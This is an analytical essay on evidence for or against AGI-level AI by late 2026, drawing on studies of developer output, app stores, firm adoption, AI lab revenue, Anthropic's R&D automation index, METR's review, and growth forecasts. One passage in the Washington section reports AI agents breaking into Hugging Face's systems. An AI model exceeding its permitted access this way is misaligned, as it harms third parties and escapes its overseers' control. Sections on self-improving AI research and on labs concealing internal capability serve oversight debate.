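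The model is very simple, and the 30% figure has weaknesses. It adds up effects that Demirer and colleagues measured on different groups of developers. It also counts the effect of autonomous agents on releases as zero, because those agents cannot issue a release themselves. If an agent's work let its owner finish a new version sooner, the true figure is higher. The figure could also be too high, because programmers may adopt new tools just when they are about to be busy. Developers who took up Docker, a popular tool without AI, were saving 23% more changes half a year later.

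*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) finds an even smaller effect on output. It examines 30 million sets of code changes by 160,000 developers, using a program that detects AI-written code. AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) in the United States, but the estimated gain in code contributions was only 3.6%. Much of the AI-written code presumably replaced code that people would have written themselves.

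If AGI-level systems were in general use among programmers, the percentages in the table would not shrink so much from top to bottom. Such a system could test and fix the product and write the documentation as well as produce the code. Releases might still lag at companies that require a person to approve each one, but an individual developer on GitHub can usually issue a release at any time. The small increase in releases is therefore better evidence against AGI-level AI being in use than slow software approval at a bank would be.

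However, this study's data end in early 2026, and the effect of Claude Code rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model in November 2025. The gap between code and releases may have narrowed since then.

### New apps without new users

The renaissance Patel asked about had already begun by then, if measured only by how much software developers publish. Demirer and colleagues found that developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google's Android store, a long decline stopped and partly reversed. Only SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no change.

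People did not use more new software as a result. For each month's new apps, Demirer and colleagues totaled the downloads within three months of release. Apple does not publish downloads, so they counted ratings for its apps instead. The totals stayed flat on Apple and Android and fell on Chrome. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not helped consumers much, even by suiting their tastes better. The evidence about tastes is weaker than they suggest. If the number of new Apple apps doubled from 40,000 to 80,000 a month while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number that found at least a small audience would still rise from 8,400 to 11,200. Some people may also be using AI to write programs just for themselves, which would never appear in a store.

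Still, the flat totals are plausible. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so they can use a new app only by spending less time on old ones. They also have to find it among 100,000 others. Releasing more apps solves neither problem, and Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are bad or just hard to find.

This limits what we can learn about AGI from app-store data. An AGI-level system might write a hundred excellent games a day without increasing the time people spend playing. Its effect would be easier to see in software that businesses use internally, where a better program saves money even if it has few users. App-store data leave out most of that software.

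### How many firms use AI, and what they earn from it

Outside software, few records are this detailed, and most of the evidence comes from surveys. When the Census Bureau asked American firms the same question in November 2025 and July 2026, the share that said they used AI rose from about 18% to about 22%. At that pace, half of all firms would use it by early 2031.

A survey of whether firms use AI doesn't measure how much they use it or how capable it is. The company that He and colleagues studied would have answered yes throughout, but its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. A firm that switched to an AGI-level system would also keep answering yes. The survey also counts a bakery and a bank as one firm each, so the share of firms using AI may differ a lot from the share of workers using it. Still, it would be odd for nearly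 four-fifths of firms to report using no AI if AGI-level systems had been on general sale at a modest price for a year or two.

Big companies are further ahead in using AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, finds that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

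The agents may be useful even though profits are flat. If every insurer cut its costs by the same amount, competition would force them to lower their premiums, and customers would get the benefit. But this takes time, and the first firms to use an AGI-level system should earn unusually high profits until their rivals catch up. Two-fifths of large firms are expanding their use of agents, so more of them should have noticed some effect on profit than a year earlier. There has been no such increase, which suggests either that most of the projects are young or that the agents still need a lot of expensive human help.

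### Young workers in exposed jobs

If AI can do the work of a junior employee, employers may stop hiring juniors before they dismiss anyone. The best-known evidence for this is the Stanford study known as "Canaries", by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. In its August 2026 update, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The update also reports no widespread displacement of workers.

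Both findings can be true because the group is small. If young people in highly exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce (a figure chosen for illustration), a 19% shortfall among them is about 0.4% of all jobs. That would matter a great deal to those graduates but would hardly show in national employment.

Remote work could also explain why young people have lost ground in jobs exposed to AI. Most jobs that AI can do are done at a computer, and people can often do these from home. Beginners learn less from colleagues they seldom meet, so firms that work remotely may prefer to hire people who already know the job. If remote work caused the decline, it should have started with the pandemic and should also appear in jobs that suit remote work but not AI. A decline caused by AI should have started after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and should also appear in exposed jobs that people do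 in an office.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the pattern would not look much like AGI in general use. A system as good as skilled people could replace a forty-year-old analyst as well as a new graduate, and replacing the analyst would save the employer more money. Firms are slower to dismiss experienced staff than to leave a vacancy unfilled, which could protect older workers for a year or two. After that, they would probably lose jobs too, or at least their pay would stop rising, unless cheaper services created enough new demand to keep them busy.

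### What AI companies' sales can show

AI companies' revenue measures what people pay for AI rather than what they say about it in surveys. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year, reaching $9–10 billion in 2025, and that the company added another few billion in January 2026. Those are the company's own figures, but later ones come from unnamed sources. Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion by the end of July, and Axios reported in September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief had given a figure of over $20 billion for 2025.

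If the reports are right, the two companies together were selling at a rate of about $135 billion a year. That is about 0.4% of an American GDP of roughly $32 trillion, although some of their customers are abroad. It is also about 0.3% of the world's wages, which Patel puts at $50 trillion.

How much work that revenue represents depends on the price. Suppose AGI-level systems did a tenth of the world's paid work, which people now earn $5 trillion a year for doing. If the sellers charged a tenth of the human wage, they would take in $500 billion a year, almost four times the $135 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic take in. Revenue would be that low only if they charged less than 3% of the wage. So revenue is fairly strong evidence that AI is not yet doing a tenth of the world's work, but much weaker evidence that it is not doing one or two percent.

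Prices could be that low because competition between companies selling similar models pushes the price toward the cost of running them, however valuable the work is. The company in He and colleagues' study was paying about $10,000 a year per developer for Claude Code by April 2026. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year and AI made her output worth 46% more, the company was getting $92,000 of extra work for that money. Anthropic would then receive about a ninth of the value as revenue. People who use free chatbots also get value that adds nothing to revenue.

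The same company also shows how AI companies' revenue can exaggerate the gains from AI. Its spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.7. Part of the increase in spending came from developers switching from another tool, but the cost of each pull request still rose steeply. Firms may also buy AI they do not yet know how to use. Some are running trials they will abandon, and some have made AI use compulsory. He et al. mention that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools, and employees who fear for their jobs will use AI whether or not it helps.

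Fast growth in sales is therefore a poor sign of AGI. Amodei said that even a country of geniuses would not be "an infinitely compelling product". He guessed that it might let a company with revenue already in the hundreds of billions of dollars multiply that revenue by three to ten each year. Anthropic's run rate rose more than sixfold in the first seven months of 2026, though from a much smaller base, and in February Amodei had been certain that the geniuses did not exist. Growth that fast from several hundred billion dollars would be harder to explain without the geniuses, because customers would soon be spending trillions, and few firms would spend so much on trials.

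## Signs from laboratories, science and government

Sales figures and surveys cover only AI that people outside the developer can use, which in late 2026 did not include the best models. By the end of November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. To find out what such models are doing, one has to look at the laboratories, at science, and at what informed people do.

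### What an unsold system would change

The most direct sign of an AGI-level system at work inside a laboratory would be faster progress in AI, because its developer would most want to use it for AI research. The developer would probably also shift computing power from customers or experiments to its own agents. It might hire fewer junior researchers and publish results that nobody expected from a team of its size.

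OpenAI did shift its use of computing power in 2026. In July it said that the share of its research computing used for "internal coding inference" (running models to write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have been 1% or less at the start of the year.

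A chart that OpenAI published in September shows the same change in dollars. The median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. At $600 a day, spending over a working year comes to about $150,000, as much as many engineers earn. The programmer Simon Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra (Willison (2026)). If so, the new model's effect was visible in OpenAI's accounts more than a month before its release, but outsiders saw the chart only after the release.

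Hiring is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a few years, nearly all of it AI. A company with such a workforce might need fewer researchers but more salespeople and security engineers, so its total headcount would be weak evidence.

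### How much a laboratory could hide

Computing capacity limits the size of a secret AI workforce. Tom's Hardware calls computing capacity the binding constraint on AI that improves itself, and chips and grid connections take years to add. An H100 chip draws 700 watts. If cooling and other equipment add 50% to that, one gigawatt, enough for a very large data center, powers about 950,000 chips. At Cunningham's rate of one AI worker per chip, that is almost a million workers.

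A million AI workers doing ordinary jobs at human speed would raise American output by about 0.4%. If they worked on AI research instead, they would outnumber the human staff of any laboratory by more than a hundred to one. Utilities would notice the power used by an AI workforce as large as a country's, but a company could secretly run enough AI researchers to transform its own field.

The limit is also rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, and better software may let each chip do more work.

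Anthropic said its most-used internal platform had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If each agent matched a skilled person working at normal speed, and all of them worked in the wider economy, they would add about 0.01% to American output.

### Anthropic's index and OpenAI's intern

Anthropic now publishes the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of its research is done by AI. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" work at AL4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in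 February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorting them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude may have misjudged how much of the work AI did. The list may also include jobs that people took on only because Claude made them easy, which would raise the share.

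The index doesn't measure speed either. If the 26% were also a share of working time and Claude now did that work instantly, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), because the other 74% would still take as long as before. For the pace to double, the remaining work would also have to take about a third less time.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defined this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, uses figures from the same post to show how often the models still needed human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. The task length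 at which they succeeded 80% of the time was also about 15 minutes. That length was no greater in July than over the year so far.

Naam compares this 15-minute figure with the roughly four hours that benchmark scores would suggest for GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had by July. Some of this 16-fold gap may come from how people use the tools. Researchers may step in out of impatience when the model would have managed alone, and they may give a better model vaguer and harder tasks of the same length. Both habits would keep the measured figure low while the models improved. Still, an AGI-level AI researcher would not need human help with one in seven 15-minute tasks.

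### METR's look inside Anthropic

METR published better evidence on 5 November, from an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. METR's researchers interviewed staff and saw scores for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main result, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's overall estimate, which allows for more kinds of error, was about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3.

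METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance had caused about 80% of it.

Other measures made the change look much bigger. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Cunningham and colleagues cite company figures showing that each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These reported gains accompanied only a twofold gain in progress, much as developers on GitHub wrote far more code but released only slightly more software.

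A doubling is much less than one would expect from 30,000 researchers as good as people, unless they lacked computing power for experiments. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still contributed to research mainly by helping people, not by working fully autonomously. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

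Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own reservations. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

These uncertainties matter because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance has doubled the pace of progress. If AI caused 80% of a rise in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised it to about 1.7. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 to 2.6. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) found no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from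 the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then changed its position and declared the threshold met in a stock-market filing of 10 November, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The declaration is therefore a forecast and doesn't show that Anthropic had observed a doubling due to AI.

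Outsiders had mostly missed the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that there had been one jump, with Claude Mythos, and no change in the trend. He adds that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress in 2026 to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast as before. If people who follow AI for a living can underestimate a change of this size for months, it is doubtful that we would know about an AGI-level system inside a laboratory. Anthropic had, however, published estimates of at least 1.5 and then 1.7 in the weeks before METR's report.

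### Can the feedback sustain itself?

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI leads to still better AI. Whether this process can keep accelerating without more people or chips depends on how much of each gain carries over into the next. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a product:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of algorithms on AI ability > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing a developer needs to train a model of a given ability.

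1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a lasting 1% increase in effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
2. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's ECI score by about 0.065 points.
3. Each extra ECI point has made AI research about 9% more productive since coding agents appeared. The 0.065 points therefore add about 0.59% to effective research effort, and the cycle starts again.

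The rounds shrink from 1% to 0.59% to 0.34% and add up to about 2.4%. At 15% per ECI point instead of 9%, they would stop shrinking, and progress would accelerate by itself. At 9%, the feedback is not self-sustaining, but it still more than doubles the long-run effect of extra research effort, so METR's finding of a doubled pace does not prove a runaway process. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It shows that fast progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.

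The 9% is the least reliable number because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity, which they tend to overestimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the figure has been rising. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Naam is more sceptical. He calculates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, whereas the figures above imply a factor of about 1.7. Both estimates put the feedback below the threshold, but they differ on whether one or two good model generations could close the gap. Naam also saw no acceleration in AI progress when he wrote in September. METR's data from unreleased models have since weakened that part of his case, at least for Anthropic. His point about diminishing returns still stands, and Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence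 explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found each unit of AI progress becoming more expensive.

Even self-sustaining AI progress might not affect the economy for a while. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that raise economic output. A model could become superhuman at making training cheaper without getting much better at running a warehouse or selling insurance, because there is little data to learn those jobs from. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) likewise argues that automating AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence.

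### Why mathematics would come first

The most striking scientific claims of 2026 came from mathematics. In September, OpenAI reported that an AI had resolved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. Patel says the AI needed 88 hours. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

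Accepting a Lean proof requires little trust in OpenAI, because anyone can rerun the check, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Specialists could hardly have refereed hundreds of papers by the end of the year, so those results remain claims until they do. The Navier–Stokes proof could not have won its prize in 2026, because the rules require two years of scrutiny after publication.

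An advanced AI would probably change mathematics before medicine or industry. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that an AI can generate a huge number of problems, check its solutions, and train on the correct ones. It can do all of this on a computer, and a finished proof doesn't need a factory, a licence, customers, or the clinical trials that hold up a new drug.

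Mathematics is therefore a sensitive test of what AI can do, but it reveals little about how general a system is. A system that proves open theorems meets one item in Amodei's description of powerful AI, but it may lack the other abilities, just as chess programs are superhuman at chess and useless at everything else. Even a hundred correct proofs would add almost nothing to GDP. Still, a laboratory can have a far better system than the public knows about. The public learned of this model only because OpenAI chose to publish its work.

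Patel thinks AI research will follow the same path as mathematics, because it too has many easy gains for anyone persistent enough to find them. A METR experiment gives some reason for doubt. Volunteers have spent years competing to train a small language model, NanoGPT, as fast as possible, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 of human work. It then gave six AI models the same task and up to $10,000 each, enough to pay for about four such improvements by a person. The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions, even though results are easy to check by timing the training. The models dated from early 2026 and started from code that people had already optimised heavily, so the result may not hold for the system that wrote the 722 manuscripts.

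### What Washington knew

Amodei said that the people in the room with him and "everyone in Washington" would know if AGI-level AI existed. By the end of 2026, officials in Washington were taking AI far more seriously than in February, but they disagreed about what they were seeing.

About 1,337 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Clark's newsletter. In it, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax", as Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Later that month, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary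 White House accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The United States and China also agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios.

Almost all of this was a reaction to AI that people expected. The employees asked for tools to control the pace of a process that was still under way. Amodei wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its successors without people, but might be able to "in the near future". He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and he wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

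Some measures were responses to AI that already existed. OpenAI paused part of its training after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an incident shows that the agents are capable and badly controlled, but not that they can do nearly all cognitive work. A government could have good reasons to act on it even if nobody believed that AGI had arrived.

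Outsiders can't easily verify the companies' restraint either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can observe whether the company follows the 14-day rule. Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the delay was probably real.

Officials' silence about AGI is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because many of them might not recognise it. Mowshowitz claims in *The Three AI Pills* that most people in policy and government underestimate even the effects of current models, though he cites no survey. But METR needed 11 weeks and confidential data to estimate the pace of progress at one company, and very few officials have had that much time or access. Amodei's remark is more plausible if "Washington" means the few people briefed by the laboratories and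 intelligence agencies.

### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no sign would ever bring general agreement that AGI was close. He begins with an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in forms. When students were alone, 75% reported the smoke, but only 10% did when they sat with two actors who ignored it.

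Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable, since everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that AGI has no such alarm, only ambiguous signs, and that anyone who reacts to them risks looking foolish. He also doubts that experts would recognise when AGI is close, and cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, two years before he and his brother flew.

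METR's report was the closest thing to an alarm in 2026. Many forecasters moved their dates for advanced AI closer after it came out. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz collects their reactions and asks why they needed METR when the companies had been saying the same thing for months. Yudkowsky could answer that they had all seen the evidence and were waiting for someone respectable to act on it first. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in impressive claims, so it made sense to wait for an outside check.

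After the report, Naam and others still argued that AI research would run into diminishing returns, and Tech Trenches treated Anthropic's later warnings as marketing. Gary Marcus had already pointed out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that the executives who announced a singularity had not defined it, and that some employers were rehiring people they had expected AI to replace.

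This supports Yudkowsky's view of the public and politicians, but it supports his view of specialists less strongly, since many of them changed their minds within days of seeing good evidence. The test is also incomplete, because the specialists agreed only that progress had accelerated, and most of them, including Amodei, still thought AGI had not arrived. If an AGI-level system did appear, its developer might well recognise it long before anyone else agreed.

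### What companies could disclose

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, has proposed several indicators that would make a hidden acceleration easier to see. Mogensen and Stockton, in *Beyond benchmarks*, summarise them from an interview:

- Companies would publish their highest internal benchmark scores on a fixed schedule, for example every three months, whether or not they released a model.
- They would report what fraction of the changes to their code AI had both mostly written and mostly reviewed.
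- They would disclose how much authority over higher-level decisions they gave to AI.
- They would run randomised trials of new tools on their own staff.

Scheduled scores would have helped most in 2026, since the acceleration at Anthropic became clear only when METR included unreleased models. The figure for code that AI both writes and reviews is more informative than the usual claim about how much code AI writes, because it shows where people have stopped taking part. It could still mislead if a company dropped human review to save time rather than because the AI had become reliable. Trials would be harder to run well, as METR found when developers refused to work without AI.

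Cunningham and colleagues would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With those numbers, economists could replace the 9% in their calculation, which is based on engineers' impressions, with a better estimate.

Companies have reasons to refuse. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could become "a roadmap for others to go faster". A third party could publish an industry average, but Cotra doubts that this would hide much, because with so few leading laboratories, people could guess each one's figures. Companies could instead report in confidence to a government agency. Cotra is sceptical of that too, because nobody yet knows which indicators matter, and a small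 agency without much technical staff might be slow to understand them. If it did understand them, it would have to persuade everyone else to act on data they could not see. She compares this to asking governments to contain Covid when only they had the infection figures.

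## Forecasts and bets on when broad effects will appear

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth run from less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to about 30%. This range overstates the disagreement, because some forecasters predict how fast the economy will grow, while others predict how fast it would grow if AGI arrived.

### Forecasts with and without AGI

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the American economy can sustain growth of about 1.8% a year. According to Faster, Please!'s *AI's phony war?*, the CBO and the Federal Reserve both project growth under 2% for the next decade, and Goldman Sachs, one of the most optimistic big banks, projects just over 2%.

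Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists fourteen estimates of what AI will add to economic growth. The lowest, which doesn't involve AGI, comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He assumes that AI can help with 20% of the economy's tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He also assumes that AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each automated task. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so productivity rises by about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose estimate also doesn't involve AGI, used the same formula but read the studies behind each number differently and got 0.68 points a year, almost ten times as much.

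Near the top of the list, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh have the economy growing by 18% a year. They reach this by supposing that machines will be able to do every task within twenty years, so the figure is no guide to whether they think that will happen. The highest entry is the 30% a year that Epoch AI's GATE model gives for 2035, and its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years. (Cunningham lists both figures as additions to normal growth, but they are totals.)

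Some institutions also borrowed from others on the list, so the fourteen estimates are not all independent. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed a gain of 1.5 points a year partly because Goldman Sachs had estimated about that much, and economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund adapted Acemoglu's method.

Amodei's figure of 10–15% annual growth is also conditional. Moll and Imas report him saying that AI *could* push growth that high, and someone who doubts that his country of geniuses will arrive soon can accept the number without expecting to see it. The *AI 2040* scenario depends on even more, because its growth follows a treaty between the United States and China to delay superintelligence. American output grows by 50% in 2032 and then by an average of 100% a year through 2037, reaching 48 times its 2031 level. Faster, Please!'s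 *FP! Week In Review #41* treats the scenario's economics as absurd.

An economist can also forecast low growth while believing that AGI would cause explosive growth. Suppose she sees a 14% chance of AGI-level AI by 2030, and expects growth of 15% a year if it comes and 2% otherwise. Her median forecast is 2%, because the slower outcome is much more likely, although her average is 3.8%. To learn what she thinks AGI would do, someone has to ask her what growth she expects if it arrives.

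### What economists expect from very capable AI

The question also has to be specific. The Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would bring "a substantial increase" in the growth of income per person over ten years. Someone who expects growth to rise by half a percentage point and someone who expects it to rise by ten could both say yes.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, avoided both problems. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents received descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast growth overall and under each scenario.

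In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, does better work than any freelance programmer or paralegal, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. The scenario goes beyond AGI-level AI because it includes robots. Karger and colleagues reminded participants that the scenarios described only what AI could do, and that regulation or slow adoption might delay its use.

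| Median forecast of GDP growth per year | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 2025–2029, if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2045–2049, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| 2045–2049, if progress is rapid | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |

On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Their overall forecast for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

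The forecasts for 2025–2029 are a poor guide to what AGI would do, because the AI in the rapid scenario need not exist until the end of 2030. By 2045 it would have existed for at least fourteen years, but the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5%, one percentage point more than in the overall forecast. If the median economist is right, AGI-level AI could be in use for years before such a small rise stood out from normal variation in output. Labor force participation might be a clearer sign. Economists expect 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with 59.2% if it is slow.

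The economists' most common reason for their modest forecasts was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, lower immigration, and shortages of energy and chips. But they were far from certain, and when Karger and colleagues combined their individual ranges, the result was about a one-in-ten chance of growth above 8.4% in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid.

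The sample is small and may not be representative. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted finished the survey, which took about eight hours, and the economists who finished were younger and more often European than those who did not. Reweighting to correct for this changed the growth forecasts only a little. The survey also closed before most of the advances of 2026. Those advances may have changed participants' views about how soon such AI will arrive, though perhaps not about what it would do.

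### Capability or consequences

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in their participants' long-run forecasts came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. They were testing Cunningham's argument that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become, and their result contradicts it.

Both findings can be right because they describe disagreements among different people. Acemoglu models AI that does 4.6% of tasks, while Korinek and Suh model AI that does all of them, so much of the gap between their published numbers comes from the difference in capability. Karger and colleagues asked all their respondents about the same three levels of AI. They also seem to have recruited few people who expect explosive growth, since even their median AI expert expects growth of 5.3% in the rapid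 scenario.

Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mostly about capability. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo sees a better than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040. But he and Tamay Besiroglu have given roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labor.

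In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu assumed AI that could do most or all human tasks and asked whether the economy would then grow at about 20% a year, ten times its twentieth-century rate, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, while Clancy, an economist, put it at 10–20%.

Clancy imagined innovation as a long list of tasks that all have to be finished. Each year machines take over 1% of them, and the people who did those tasks move to the rest. But ideas get harder to find, so each task needs 1% more work than the year before. The two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%, much as it did through a century of automation. Growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers every task.

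Besiroglu expected economic growth to become much faster. Engineers designed most earlier machines for one small part of production, and firms had to reorganise around each of them. A single AI could take on many tasks, and companies can train a better one by buying more computing power. He expected that the computing power needed to automate 90% of tasks would arrive no more than a few decades after the amount needed for the first 20%. If AI automated 75% of tasks, he thought, ten times as many digital workers might raise output as much as doubling every human input, and he expected the number of digital workers to grow at least that much. With capability settled, the main remaining disagreement was over how quickly machines would move from the easy tasks to the hard ones.

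### Why argument has not closed the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute, which also ran the survey, has twice tried to settle this by discussion, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), whose author took the sceptical side in the 2023 debate. In 2022 the institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts how likely the world economy was to grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5% and the median expert 25%.

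Participants then read each other's arguments, and the institute rewarded them for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5% while the experts' had not changed, so the gap between the groups had grown from fivefold to tenfold. Later, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

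The explanation in Asterisk is that the arguments on both sides, including the economic models, are weak. People therefore mostly keep their initial beliefs, which come from a lifetime of evidence that has little to do with AI.

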